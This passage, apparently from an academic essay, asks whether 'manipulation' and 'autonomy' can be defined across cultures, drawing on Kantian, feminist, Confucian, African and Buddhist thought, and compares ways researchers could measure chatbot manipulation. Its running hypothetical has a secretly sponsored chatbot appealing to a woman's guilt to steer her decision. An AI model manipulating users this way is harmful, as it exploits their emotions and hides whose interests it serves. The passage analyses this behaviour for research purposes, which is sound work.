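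She might also resent her sense of duty and still recognise it as part of who she is. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy have trouble with some agents because endorsement comes in two distinct forms, both of which contribute to autonomy. A researcher who asked only whether the woman was happy with her motives might therefore miss whether she recognised them as part of who she is.

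Procedural accounts of autonomy allow for strong attachments, though critics often call them individualistic. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, points out that someone may conclude after critical reflection that certain ties are inescapable because they make her who she is. The amount of reflection that some procedural accounts demand is more worrying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that acting on a whim can express a person's deepest commitments better than acting on motives she has examined. A daughter who stays near her parents without ever asking herself why may still be governing her own life.

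### Kant and self-imposed duties

For Immanuel Kant, autonomy is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. This law can't depend on a person's desires or on anything else particular to her, so she must be able to will it for everyone. Other people owe her respect because she has this capacity, and they may not treat her merely as a means. An employer who secretly pays for guilt-inducing advice treats the woman merely as a means, and wrongs her even if she ignores the advice.

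Kant's idea is harder to use for deciding whether a particular choice was autonomous. If she stays only out of love for her parents, her choice falls short of his standard on a strict reading, even though nobody has influenced her. A Kantian definition of manipulation probably works better if it concerns how the influencer treated her capacity to reason.

Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, leaves more room for particular ties. She thinks that people acquire obligations through their "practical identities", the ways of seeing themselves that guide their judgements about what matters. Everyone shares an identity as a moral being, which produces universal duties. Other identities, which could include being someone's daughter, bind only the people who hold them. If the woman sees herself that way, her duty to her parents comes from her own autonomy, and a chatbot that reminds her of it appeals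 to a law she has given herself.

Kant and Frankfurt thus disagree about what autonomy is, although people usually file both under "Western" thought.

### Relational accounts

Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to presuppose a self-sufficient reasoner unaffected by relationships and emotions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. Later feminists tried to rebuild the idea as relational autonomy, a term that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar used broadly for any account that recognises how socialisation and power affect the self. Such an account can still be procedural. For example, a daughter may learn to make up her own mind because her parents let her practise, and an influence may violate her autonomy by persuading her that she can't be trusted with her own life.

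Marina Oshana makes the stronger claim that social conditions are part of what autonomy is, as well as helping people to develop it. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, summarises her conditions: a person must be able to pursue goals that differ from those of anyone who dominates her, must have enough options that nobody can coerce her into caring for others, and must have a wide range of rights. Oshana imagines two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one of them lives in a society that offers no way out of that life. Oshana considers that woman less autonomous than the other.

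Suppose the woman with the job offer is an only child and her parents have no pension. On Oshana's account, she may have lacked autonomy before she opened the chatbot, and an honest conversation wouldn't restore it. Oshana's standard may well capture something important about her life, but it doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. A study that used it to compare countries could measure differences in their pension systems rather than in the chatbot's influence.

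Oshana's conditions also make autonomy less neutral between ways of life, which Christman regards as a serious drawback. Someone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's authority, for instance in a religious order, may not count as autonomous. Mackenzie has since proposed treating autonomy as having several separable dimensions, which might let a researcher record that the woman had few options but reasoned well about them.

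### Family decisions in East Asian medicine

In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, Ruiping Fan (1997) argues that Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no "abstract content". Many bioethicists think that regions may interpret the principle differently as long as this content stays the same. According to Fan, the Western principle requires the individual to decide, treats what is good for him as subjective, and promotes independence. The East Asian principle requires the family to decide, treats the good as objective, and upholds "harmonious dependence".

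Suppose an old man with cancer wants to refuse chemotherapy, but his wife and children think he should have it. His refusal settles the matter under self-determination, whereas family-determination requires him and his family to work out together what is actually good for him. Under the second principle, a doctor who accepted his signed refusal without their knowledge would violate their autonomy as a family.

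Fan's contrast involves all three kinds of disagreement, about what autonomy demands, how much independence matters and who decides. It most strongly supports a difference over whether the individual or the family decides. A family that runs its own affairs without interference from doctors looks rather like an individual who does the same. If the two principles shared no content, it would be hard to say why both should be called principles of autonomy.

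Other scholars of Confucianism reject Fan's reading. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, argues that Confucian teachings, properly understood, don't put the family first in this way. In Kwan's interpretation, the classical ideal of harmony is peaceful cooperation among people with diverse moral personalities, who needn't agree. On this view, family-determination contradicts the ideal that is supposed to justify it, because it aims at agreement.

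*Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect* defends a single principle of respect for autonomy, and argues that family-based decisions are compatible with it through "specification", or filling in a general principle for a particular setting. For example, a patient might exercise his autonomy by asking his family to decide. In practice this differs from Fan's proposal of family-determination only when the patient changes his mind, because specification presumably still lets him make the final decision.

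People in Taiwan have argued for years about whether the patient or the family should make medical decisions, so a researcher can't infer who decides from where a patient lives. One discussion in *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* describes the East Asian family as a sphere of affection and cooperation, which people sometimes proudly contrast with "Western atomistic individualism". Another in the same volume calls family paternalism the biggest obstacle to self-determination for dying patients in Taiwan, and reports that patient-rights groups were persuading more people to insist on informed consent. In *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy"), a member of a hospital ethics committee welcomes the attempt to bring the family into the concept of autonomy, but worries that family-determination forces a choice between patient and family and may expose patients to harmful pressure from patriarchal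 relatives. The committee reviews organ donations between living people and checks, among other things, whether the donor is under obvious pressure. Taiwan now has a Patient Right to Autonomy Act, and *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* lists respect for patients' autonomy in medical decisions among the law's three main aims.

### Persons and communities in African philosophy

*African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* quotes a 1984 essay in which the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that in African thought "it is the community which defines the person as person". In his view, people become persons by carrying out the obligations of their positions in life, and they can fail to become persons. In a later essay, *Community, Communism, Communitarianism*, Menkiti says that the communal character of the African conception of the person ought to be uncontroversial.

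In *Person and community in African thought*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye (2002) disputes much of this. He agrees that nobody chooses to be born into a community and that nobody flourishes without one, and he cites a maxim of the Akan people of Ghana that, unlike a palm tree, a person is not complete alone. But he thinks that the community only partly makes people who they are. Menkiti had drawn on the English habit of calling a baby "it", as though the baby weren't yet a person. Gyekye answers that the Akan language uses one pronoun for old men, newborn babies and dogs, so by that argument an old man wouldn't be a person either. Akan speakers do say of a cruel man that he "is not a person", but they are criticising his conduct. Gyekye thinks that people who disappoint their community lose social status but remain persons.

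Gyekye defines autonomy as having a rational will of one's own, which enables people to set at least some of their own goals and pursue them. He thinks people can step back from their community's values and revise or reject them. Christman could accept most of that. Gyekye departs from liberal philosophers mainly in how much weight he gives autonomy, because he ranks duties above rights and would occasionally override individual rights to protect the community. For example, he thinks people owe care to their aged parents without first asking whether their parents have a right to it. He also insists that people have duties to themselves, including a duty to develop their abilities, and says that nobody has to devote their whole life to others. On Gyekye's account, the woman may have duties both to others and to herself, and the chatbot mentioned only one of these.

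Menkiti's view seems to imply a deeper difference about what kind of being governs itself, though how deep depends on how one reads him. In *Matolino's misunderstanding of Menkiti's African moral view of the person and community*, Ikuenobe (2017) reads Menkiti as describing moral personhood and rejects Bernard Matolino's metaphysical reading. If Ikuenobe is right, Menkiti is closer to Gyekye than Gyekye thought. *The Menkiti-Gyekye conversation* criticises the debate's framework, arguing that Menkiti adopted a dichotomy from modern philosophy, and examines whether Gyekye avoids it.

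Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, holds that individuals have moral standing because they are capable of communal relationships, in which people identify with one another and care about one another's good. Someone with a view like his could fault the secret employer for faking a caring relationship, without deciding whether the individual or the community comes first.

None of these philosophers establishes what Africans believe. Gyekye takes most of his examples from Akan, and he says it isn't clear which version of communitarianism, if any, African traditions contain.

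### Buddhist views of agency

Procedural accounts usually assume that desires belong to a self. Most Buddhist schools deny that anyone has a lasting self. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a Greek king and a monk, the monk says that his name is only a convenient label for a collection of parts, as "chariot" is for wheels, axle and frame. Buddhists have disagreed about how far to take this. An early school, the Pudgalavāda, held that persons are real in some sense, and its rivals attacked it for that.

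Buddhists can deny a lasting self and still hold that people act. In an early discourse, a brahmin tells the Buddha that nobody acts on their own initiative. The Buddha asks how the brahmin can say this when he has just walked up by himself and will walk away by himself. Another early discourse identifies karma, the action that shapes a person's future, with intention.

These texts bear on which theories of autonomy could apply across traditions, though they don't offer one themselves. A Buddhist might see little point in asking whether the woman's wish to stay came from her true self. He could still ask whether she decided with a clear mind or out of craving and fear, and could object to a chatbot that stirred up the fear. This difference over what autonomy is makes accounts based on competence, such as the ability to think clearly and respond to reasons, more likely to apply across traditions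 than accounts based on authenticity.

### Who speaks for a culture?

A government's or philosopher's description of what a culture values may reflect what the culture's more powerful members want. Amartya Sen raised this objection to appeals to "Asian values", which some governments used in the 1990s to resist demands for political rights. In his lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen (1997) challenged the idea that freedom is foreign to Asia. He quoted a Chinese foreign-ministry spokesman who said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own." In the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values*, he points out that Gandhi and Sun Yat-sen were defending democracy and civil rights a century ago. He also wrote in an article on Rediff that one can find hardly any general divide of this sort between Western and non-Western intellectual history.

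David, in *Asian values and global standards*, reports the defenders' reply that powerful nations use supposedly global standards to justify interfering in weaker ones. This may be true, and it is a reason to be careful about who enforces a standard, but it doesn't show that the citizens of the weaker nations care less about their rights.

Sen's argument doesn't refute Fan, who is writing about families' role in medical care. But a grandfather can claim to speak for a family much as a minister claims to speak for a country. Gyekye recognizes the political version of this problem, observing that Kwame Nkrumah, Léopold Senghor and other leaders of newly independent African states were anxious to root their socialism in traditional communal life and left little room for individual rights. Menkiti's account of personhood has also been criticized as unfairly gendered, a criticism Ikuenobe attributes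 to the philosopher Oritsegbubemi Oyowe in *Communal Social Architecture, Individual Capacities, and Menkiti's Personhood*.

Outsiders can also wrongly assume that anyone who follows a restrictive custom has no will of her own. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two caricatures, the "prisoner of patriarchy", who complies only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who believes in every part of the custom. The veiled Pirzada women Narayan discusses are neither. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them ignorant of so much. But they also value their reputations and their families' approval, and some use the burqa to go to the cinema without their husbands knowing. Narayan compares their choice to veil to accepting a bundle of goods that they lack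 the power to untie.

Her examples bear on what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to fit the options they have. A girl who can't go to school, for example, may stop wanting to. Khader warns against dismissing such preferences as not really a person's own, because oppressed people who seem mistaken about their interests have often judged correctly how a change would harm them. A Pirzada woman may keep her veil because she knows what would happen if she took it off. Khader thinks we can respect such women and still criticise their circumstances. *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* (Khader, 2017) recognises their agency while rejecting moral relativism.

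Khader mainly criticises the kind of account that Oshana defends. She imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and hides her irritation because her colleagues would otherwise think her less competent. If autonomy requires a fair society, Lydia is less autonomous than the men she works with. Respect for autonomy is a large part of what stops people from making decisions for others, so the men would have less reason to leave Lydia's decisions to her. Defenders of these accounts regard it as a strength that the accounts reflect what oppression takes away. *How progressive are multidimensional accounts of autonomy* replies to Khader that such accounts can be amended to suit feminists who work across cultures.

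Narayan prefers a "thin" notion, on which any normal adult chooses autonomously, even under strong social pressure, unless she has a serious impairment or someone has coerced her outright. She proposes this as a test of when the state may forbid a practice. It is persuasive for that purpose, since police who forcibly unveil women are almost as patriarchal as police who force them to veil. But the notion is too thin to identify manipulation, because a woman who turns down a job on a secret employer's advice has also chosen without coercion. A regulator may need the thin notion to decide whether to respect her choice and a thicker one to decide whether to punish the employer.

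### The daughter's decision

In the secret employer version of the case, most of these accounts imply that the chatbot bypassed the woman's autonomy. Kant's does because the employer used her as a means, and Christman's does if she would disown her decision on learning who paid to influence it. Family-determination doesn't excuse the employer, since an outsider would be secretly steering a decision that belongs to the family. Fan proposed this principle for medicine, so applying it to jobs is an extension. Frankfurt's account may not support the conclusion that her autonomy was bypassed, because she may fully endorse the guilt that the employer exploited.

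The open service respected her autonomy on the procedural accounts if she accepts the duty it described and had room to think. Gyekye might still object that it left out what she owes herself. On Oshana's account, the answer depends on whether she could have afforded to leave, which the service didn't control.

She could also have exercised her autonomy through her family. Fan would treat the family as the deciding unit from the start. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* starts with the individual and argues that people must be able to share authority over their own choices with others. She might, for instance, promise her parents that they will decide together. On either account, the parents have to take part. The chatbot described how hurt they would be, but it never consulted them, and hurt parents may still tell their daughter to go. Researchers could ask her whether she had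 agreed to decide with her parents and whether they had talked about the job, without taking a view on how families should work.

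## Arguments for and against a single definition

Philosophers' disagreement about what manipulation and autonomy are doesn't rule out a definition that holds across cultures, since they may not have found it yet. Someone who thinks no such definition is possible needs an argument that would apply to any definition. Moral relativists offer one, and other sceptics argue from how evaluative words work or from the difficulty of translating them.

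### Moral relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* repeats Herodotus's story about the Persian emperor Darius. Darius asked some Greeks what he would need to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they said no price would be enough. He then asked some Indians, who ate their dead, what he would need to pay them to burn the bodies, and they begged him not to speak of anything so horrid. Herodotus concluded that custom is king of all.

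Variation in customs is not enough to establish relativism. In *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, Stich, Rose and Machery describe relativism as a combination of four claims: something important, such as moral principles, varies between people or groups; the alternatives are incompatible; nobody can rationally choose between them without begging the question; and truth is therefore relative to the group. A relativist could argue about manipulation as follows.

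1. To call an influence manipulative is to say that it breaks the norms that separate fair influence from unfair influence.
2. Those norms differ between cultures, and they conflict.
3. Nobody can show that one culture's norms are better without already assuming them.
4. So whether an influence is manipulative depends on the culture, and no single definition is correct in all of them.

Cohen gives some support to the idea that manipulation depends on prevailing norms. He considers Sunstein's proposal that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection. Cohen thinks that convention determines what is sufficient, and that the relevant conventions make up a "form of life" that no definition can capture. For example, if you talk a friend into dropping her work and joining you on an adventure, whether you have manipulated her depends on what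 sort of friendship you have.

People in different cultures judge moral cases differently, but this is weaker evidence of conflicting moral norms than it seems. In one study that Stich and colleagues report, 83% of Tibetan monks and 64% of lay Tibetans thought it permissible to push a large person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, compared with under 15% of Americans. But people who share a principle can disagree about a case because they disagree about the facts. Someone who believes in rebirth may have a different idea of what the person on the bridge loses. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, looked for factual disagreements that would explain the moral ones and found none. A later comparison of Chinese and American participants found none either, but most other studies haven't looked for them. Stich and colleagues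 conclude that researchers have not yet made a convincing case that underlying moral principles vary between groups.

Two readers who both think that children mustn't abandon parents who need them may likewise disagree about the woman whom a chatbot talked out of a job abroad. One may assume that her parents will have nobody to look after them, while the other assumes that they will have a pension and a nurse.

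Relativists also have to say which group sets the standard. Stich and colleagues cite differences in moral judgement between men and women and between generations, as well as between countries. If the woman's generation thinks that appeals to family guilt are unfair and her parents' generation thinks they are fine, it is unclear whether the chatbot manipulated her, even by her own country's standards.

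The best reply to the relativist is that even if norms vary, one rule can lead to different verdicts when the facts differ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the philosopher Philippa Foot held that an act is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Wearing shoes inside a friend's house fits that definition in Japan but often doesn't in the United States. One definition of "rude" can explain both cases if we know what people in each place take as disrespect. The Greeks and the Indians, too, may have agreed that sons must honour their dead fathers and disagreed only about how. A definition of manipulation could similarly have a shared core and some local parameters, such as what buyers in a particular market know about haggling.

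This reply can be too easy, because someone could define manipulation as "influence that breaks the local norms of fair influence" and claim to have a universal definition. Similarly, "illegal" means "forbidden by the local law" everywhere, but a country may have twice as many illegal acts as its neighbour because its laws are stricter. If a researcher found that a chatbot manipulated people twice as often in one country as in another, the reason might likewise be that the first country has stricter norms of fair influence.

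We can test a local parameter by asking whether an investigator could fill it in without first deciding whether the influence was fair. She can find out what buyers know about haggling regardless of her own opinion of it. "The local norms of fair influence" fails this test because she would have to decide what counts as fair influence in that place, which is the original question.

"Fitting guilt" is a harder case. The investigator could survey the woman's town to find out which guilt its residents consider fitting, but this would measure whether the chatbot departs from local opinion. By that measure, a chatbot could make girls feel guilty about going to school without manipulating them, if most people in the town thought they should feel that way. Many people would reject that conclusion because they take "fitting" guilt to mean guilt that a person ought to feel, whatever her neighbours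 think. A definition that doesn't say which meaning it uses can be read in at least two ways.

"Autonomy" has a similar problem. Fan argues in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* that Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no content. If so, a definition with "autonomy" in its core would mean different things in the two traditions.

A core definition that mentions only what the influencer hid and what the target knew looks safer, because people seem to share much of the concept of knowledge. Suppose Bob thinks Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. Thieves have stolen the Buick and she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American, so Bob is right by luck. A small 2001 study reported that most American students of European background denied that Bob knows Jill drives an American car, while most students of East Asian background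 thought he does. According to Stich and colleagues, later studies failed to replicate this difference, and one with over 2,000 participants in 23 countries found that most people in a wide range of cultures deny knowledge in such cases. They warn against concluding that the whole concept is universal, because in another kind of case Indian participants were less sensitive to the possibility of error than Americans and Chinese.

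### Thick and contested concepts

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts such as treachery and courage. These concepts apply only when certain facts hold, and they also guide action, since the treachery of an act is normally a reason against it. John McDowell argued that the descriptive part of such a concept cannot be separated from the evaluative part. A sceptic about cross-cultural definitions could adapt his argument, which concerned words like "chaste".

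1. If a purely descriptive definition of "manipulative" were correct, an outsider could use it to tell which new cases the word applies to, without any grasp of why people object to manipulation.
2. An outsider couldn't do that.
3. So no purely descriptive definition is correct.
4. People in different cultures object to influence for different reasons, so they will extend the word to new cases in different ways, and no shared description will bring them into line.

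The claim about outsiders is persuasive for "chaste", because someone who did not understand why anyone values sexual restraint could memorise a hundred examples of chaste behaviour and still misjudge the next case.

It is less clear that "manipulative" is thick. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) points out that scientists manipulate their research subjects in experiments that an ethics board has approved. It also mentions Allen Wood's example of a politician we might applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. Wood's best argument is that calling social media manipulative seems to explain what is wrong with it, and would explain much less if "manipulative" simply meant "influencing people in a bad way". Defenders of thickness can answer that the word still contributes some description, and that the scientists are using it in a different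 sense.

Even if "manipulative" is a thick term, the people who label transcripts don't have to be outsiders of the kind McDowell had in mind. Williams thought an anthropologist could imaginatively grasp the point of a word without sharing the values behind it. A Norwegian could perhaps learn why people in a Korean town resent one appeal to family duty and welcome another. But she would need many examples and conversations to learn this, and a one-page instruction wouldn't be enough.

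The philosopher W. B. Gallie's work provides another argument against a single definition, because it gives a different reason to expect permanent disagreement. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a bowling game in which nobody keeps score and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on accuracy, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. He thinks disputes over words like "art" and "democracy" are similar.

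1. Some concepts stand for a valued achievement that has several parts and that may take new forms as circumstances change.
2. People can reasonably give the parts different weights.
3. Each side knows that others weigh the parts differently, and each has respectable arguments for its own view.
4. So argument won't settle the proper use of the concept, and anyone who lays down a single definition is taking a side.

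Autonomy fits this description well because people value it and its parts plausibly include reflection, independence, decent options and supportive relationships. Manipulation fits less well, since few people regard it as an achievement worth competing for. Disputes about manipulation may still never end, but mainly where its definition includes autonomy.

Gallie also distinguishes contested concepts from confused ones. His bowling teams compete for one title because they all learned the game by imitating the same admired example. Without a shared example, they might be playing different games, and they should stop arguing once they realized this. By that standard, Fan and Western bioethicists may not be contesting the same concept. If self-determination and family-determination share no content, they are two different ideas called autonomy, and researchers could measure both.

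The usual reply to Gallie distinguishes a concept from rival conceptions of it. John Rawls, for example, thought that people with different theories of justice still share a concept of justice and disagree about what it requires. People could similarly share a concept of manipulation as influence that works neither by force nor by good reasons, and disagree about the details. This is true, but it doesn't help a labeller much, because deciding whether a particular case is manipulation requires those details.

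Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is more useful. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes a society whose members hold opposing religious and philosophical doctrines but affirm the same political principles. Each does so for moral reasons, so their agreement, unlike a truce, can last even when it stops serving everyone's interests. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, extends the idea to civilisations, which could agree on norms of conduct "while disagreeing on why they were the right norms". He quotes the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who was certain that only his own justification of human rights had a firm foundation in truth, but was content to agree in practice with people equally certain of theirs.

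Different traditions can sometimes support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a Kantian can accept a rule that anyone who sponsors a chatbot's advice must disclose it, because a secret sponsor uses the user merely as a means. A defender of family-determination can accept the rule because outsiders shouldn't secretly steer a family's decision. *Re-envisioning Autonomy from a Confucian Viewpoint* also finds common ground between traditions, since Confucian and Christian bioethics both stress the relational side of autonomy.

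Rawls limited his proposal to constitutional democracies and admitted that a consensus isn't always possible even there. He also ruled out Kant's ideal of autonomy as a public basis for justice, because many citizens of a democracy don't share it. A law that defined manipulation as a violation of Kantian autonomy would therefore fail Rawls's test even within a democracy. Taylor has a related difficulty in finding neutral words. The Japanese scholar Yasuaki Onuma objects that "human dignity" may be too closely tied to Western philosophy, but his alternative, spiritual and material "well-being", may be too vague. Taylor doesn't think this matters much, since people need to agree only on the norms and can leave the deeper values to each tradition.

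Differences in people's reasons matter more for a definition, because people who accept a rule for different reasons may apply it differently to new cases. Suppose the employer now states at the top of every chat that it pays for the advice, but still appeals to the woman's guilt as before. The Kantian may be satisfied because the woman can take the employer's sponsorship into account, while the defender of family-determination may still object that an outsider is interfering. An overlapping consensus therefore suits a regulator with a short list of forbidden practices better than a researcher with thousands of varied transcripts.

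### Translation

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka's view of English suggests a fourth argument against a single definition. She argues that English carries the values of the people who first spoke it, even when the whole world uses it. According to *English*, a review of one of her books in Australian Book Review, she thinks "good" and "bad" are universal but "right" and "wrong" are not, and that most languages have no word for "fair".

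1. Researchers have to write a definition in some language, and they usually choose English.
2. Many English moral words have no exact equivalent in other languages.
3. A translator therefore has to choose a word that adds or removes some meaning.
4. So teams that work from translations use different definitions while believing that they share one.

"Autonomy" has several possible translations in Chinese. *自主 Autonomy*, an entry in the Taiwanese research ethics dictionary 學術倫理領域辭典, uses *zizhu* (自主), roughly "being one's own master", for a person's right and capacity to make independent decisions about treatment and research. It adds that cultural differences still challenge the idea's universality. *Autonomy*, from Decoding China, which explains Chinese political terms, uses *zizhi* (自治), the self-rule that regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang have in theory.

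Japanese writers on ethics often use the word *jiritsu* (自律). The online dictionary JapanDict translates it into German as independence, self-reliance or autonomy, but its Russian entry also includes self-control, self-discipline and self-restraint. A Japanese user asked whether a chatbot had weakened her *jiritsu* might reasonably think about her willpower. If she stayed at home out of duty, she might even say that the chatbot had strengthened her *jiritsu*.

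"Manipulation" looks easier to define across cultures, since several languages have extended a word for handling things to the handling of people. The earliest record Cohen mentions of the psychological sense in English dates from 1828. In Spanish, *manipulación* also covers food preparation, so a *manipulador de alimentos* is someone who works in a kitchen. The Chinese *caozong* (操纵) can mean operating a machine, rigging a market or controlling a person from behind the scenes. Context usually shows which sense a speaker means. But a Chinese labeller who thinks of *caozong* may expect more control than an English speaker who calls a compliment manipulative, and dictionaries don't show whether the two words are equally serious accusations.

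Poor translations can cause lasting confusion. Kawasaki (2012), in *The effect of confusion of the translation of statutory "will" or "intention"*, writes that Japanese translators in the Meiji era (1868–1912) rendered the English legal term "will" with a word that means "thought". He thinks this confusion still affects how such terms are interpreted in Japanese law and ethics, with consequences for self-determination.

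Interviews can reveal differences that dictionaries miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Barry Hallen interviewed Yoruba speakers about their central evaluative concepts to learn how far translation is determinate. A research team could similarly interview speakers about manipulation before translating any questionnaire, though this would be slow.

In *Imprisoned in English*, Wierzbicka proposes moving from ordinary English to "Minimal English", a small vocabulary of words that have counterparts in other languages. In Minimal English, one could describe the secret employer roughly like this: "Someone wants this woman to do something. Because of this, this someone says some things to her. This someone doesn't want her to know why." Most translators could probably translate that, as well as "she feels bad because she thinks it is bad to leave, but it is not bad to leave".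 Readers would understand every word and still disagree about whether it is bad to leave. Better translation helps people understand a definition, but it doesn't make them classify cases the same way.

The more general reply to the translation argument is that researchers don't have to match an everyday word. They can define a technical term for a particular purpose, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. Zoologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap thought the new concept should resemble the old one but be more exact and more fruitful, even if that made the resemblance weaker. Translators can then explain the technical term in as many sentences as their language needs.

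Institutions often have to stipulate a definition. In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) gives the example of a body that accredits medical training and has to define "competence". He writes that people argue about such words "with evidence and passion" and rarely agree, but the body still has to decide which courses to approve.

When researchers stipulate a definition, readers may not notice that it differs from the term's ordinary meaning. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, but in everyday English manipulation can be harmless. Cohen describes a parent whose small daughter refuses to take off her pyjamas. The parent tells her that if she can dress faster than he can, it will show that she is "truly a grown up". Cohen counts this as manipulation, though hardly anyone would call it harmful. Akbulut and colleagues are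 entitled to their usage because they state it openly, but a newspaper journalist who repeats their results probably won't explain it.

A stipulated definition can also miss what people complain about. If it covers only hidden goals, a researcher can truthfully report that she found no manipulation, even when users say that a chatbot manipulated them by openly playing on their guilt. Deng and Fan describe a similar problem on a larger scale in *Principlism language in contemporary Chinese bioethics*. They object that an imported vocabulary of general principles, including respect for autonomy, now dominates Chinese bioethics teaching, research and even legislation, although Chinese clinical practice centres on the family. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving what they measure a plainer name, such as "influence with a concealed goal", and discussing separately whether it amounts to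 manipulation.

### Four practical designs

Each of the four arguments rules out some ways of writing a shared definition, but none shows that one is impossible. Researchers have at least four designs to choose from. The table applies them to the open service, which has no stake in the woman's decision, and to the secret employer, which pays for the advice in order to keep her at home.

| Design | What the researcher asks | Does the open service manipulate her? | Does the secret employer? |
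|---|---|---|---|
| Thin core with local parameters | Did the system steer her towards a goal that it hid from her, given what she knew? | No | Yes |
| Informed endorsement | Once she knows the relevant facts, does she accept having been influenced in this way? | Only if she objects | Only if she objects, which is likely |
| List of tactics | Does the conversation contain a listed tactic, such as an appeal to guilt? | Yes | Yes |
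| Several definitions side by side | Which of the definitions does the case meet? | Guilt appeal; also her objection, if she has one | Guilt appeal and hidden goal; also her objection, if she has one |

The thin core works well in the case of the secret employer because researchers in any country can look for a hidden goal. The local parameter is what the woman knew. If everyone in her town knows that local firms run the free advice apps, the goal may not be hidden from her, but it would be hidden from a newcomer.

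This design misses manipulation that isn't hidden. By this definition, a companion app that openly plays on a user's loneliness to sell her a subscription doesn't manipulate her. Researchers could add unfitting guilt or fear to the core definition, but they would get different counts of manipulation from the same transcripts depending on whether they judged fittingness by the influencer's standard, the community's or the user's.

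The second design uses the woman's own informed endorsement as the test. The researcher tells her who paid for the advice and why it mentioned her parents, then asks whether she accepts having been influenced that way. This is different from asking whether she stands by her decision, because she may be glad she stayed and still resent the employer's method. If she does, the employer manipulated her by this test. The test has an advantage over the others because nobody has to guess her values from her nationality, and two women on the same street can give different answers.

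But the influence may have produced the endorsement. Suppose the woman had talked to the chatbot every evening for a year, and it had often told her that good daughters are grateful to anyone who reminds them of their duty. When she learns about the employer, she says that she is grateful. The employer passes the test because its influence shaped the standards she uses to judge it, and a more thorough manipulator would pass more easily. We could require that manipulation played no part in her endorsement, but then we would need another definition of manipulation to apply the test. We can't require that nobody has influenced her standards, because her parents and teachers have.

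Researchers could partly get around this by asking users, before their first conversation, which ways of changing their minds they would accept, and judging the system by those answers. They could also randomly assign some people to use the chatbot for several months and others not to, then show both groups the same transcript. If the users were much more tolerant of guilt appeals than the non-users, the chatbot would have changed the standard by which they judge it, and their approval would be poor evidence in its favour. The comparison wouldn't show that their new standard was worse, though, since some of them may have learned something about their families.

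Lists of tactics are the easiest design to use on a large scale. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that shows users which manipulative tactics a language model is using. The weakness of lists is that the same words can be manipulative in one context and not in another. Cohen gives the example "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the relationship, this can be a fair reminder of a choice's consequences, manipulative pressure or an outright threat. The open service and the secret employer may likewise send the woman identical messages, which a list of tactics can't distinguish.

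Lists also miss manipulation that uses no suspicious words. Cohen describes research in which people were more likely to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if that person gave a reason, even if the reason was only "because I have to make some copies". Cohen calls giving this reason manipulative, although the reason is true. The secret employer could do something similar with a dry, accurate summary of rents and taxes abroad that left out the salary. A list is therefore better for finding transcripts that deserve a closer look than for defining manipulation.

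The fourth design keeps several definitions and reports each result separately. This suits a concept that may have no common core. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that manipulation may have "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that several conditions bear on whether the word applies, but no sharp line separates sufficient combinations from insufficient ones. They add that we can study such a concept anyway, as geologists study mountains without agreeing on where hills end. Separate results also allow separate moral judgements. In their example, sulking to get your way is always bad and comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative.

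The disadvantage of using several definitions is that people can choose whichever result suits them. Suppose an audit of 1,000 conversations finds hidden goals in 10 and guilt appeals in 200, and 60 users object once they know the facts. The company could truthfully advertise a manipulation rate of 1%, and its critics could claim 20%. Each figure may also be hard to compare across countries. For example, users in one country may object less often only because they are more reluctant to complain. Researchers can limit selective reporting by deciding which figure they will use for which question before they collect any data. Hidden goals are probably the best basis for comparing countries, because that count depends least on local norms. Informed objections are better evidence of whether people in each country mind what the system did to them.

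## Surveys of what people in different countries call manipulation

Philosophers mostly test definitions of manipulation against their own reactions to invented cases, such as Barnhill's story of Janice and the cancelled holiday. Other people may react differently. Researchers could test this by showing the same conversations to people in many countries, varying one feature at a time, such as a hidden sponsor or an appeal to guilt, and asking which conversations are manipulative. Nobody seems to have published a cross-cultural test of this kind. Klenk lists what manipulation is "as a folk concept" among the open questions for research on generative AI. Existing surveys study the subject indirectly, by collecting people's own examples of manipulation or by asking whether they approve of a particular influence.

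### Examples that people volunteer

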